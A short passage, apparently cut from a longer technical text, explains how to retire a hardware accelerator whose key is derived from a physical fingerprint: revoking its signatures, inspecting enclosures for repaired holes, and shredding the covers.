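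When the accelerator is retired, deleting the helper data is not enough to destroy its key, because the fingerprint remains and anyone with a copy of the data could put it back and recover the key. The people who check the accelerator's reports should first stop accepting its signatures. An inspector can then take a complete set of readings and open some of the enclosures to look for repaired holes. The readings no longer need to stay secret if the key protects nothing else, and they would also provide the long-term aging data that the laboratory tests lack. Afterwards the operator should shred the covers, because a single hole can be repaired and attackers could practice on intact units.
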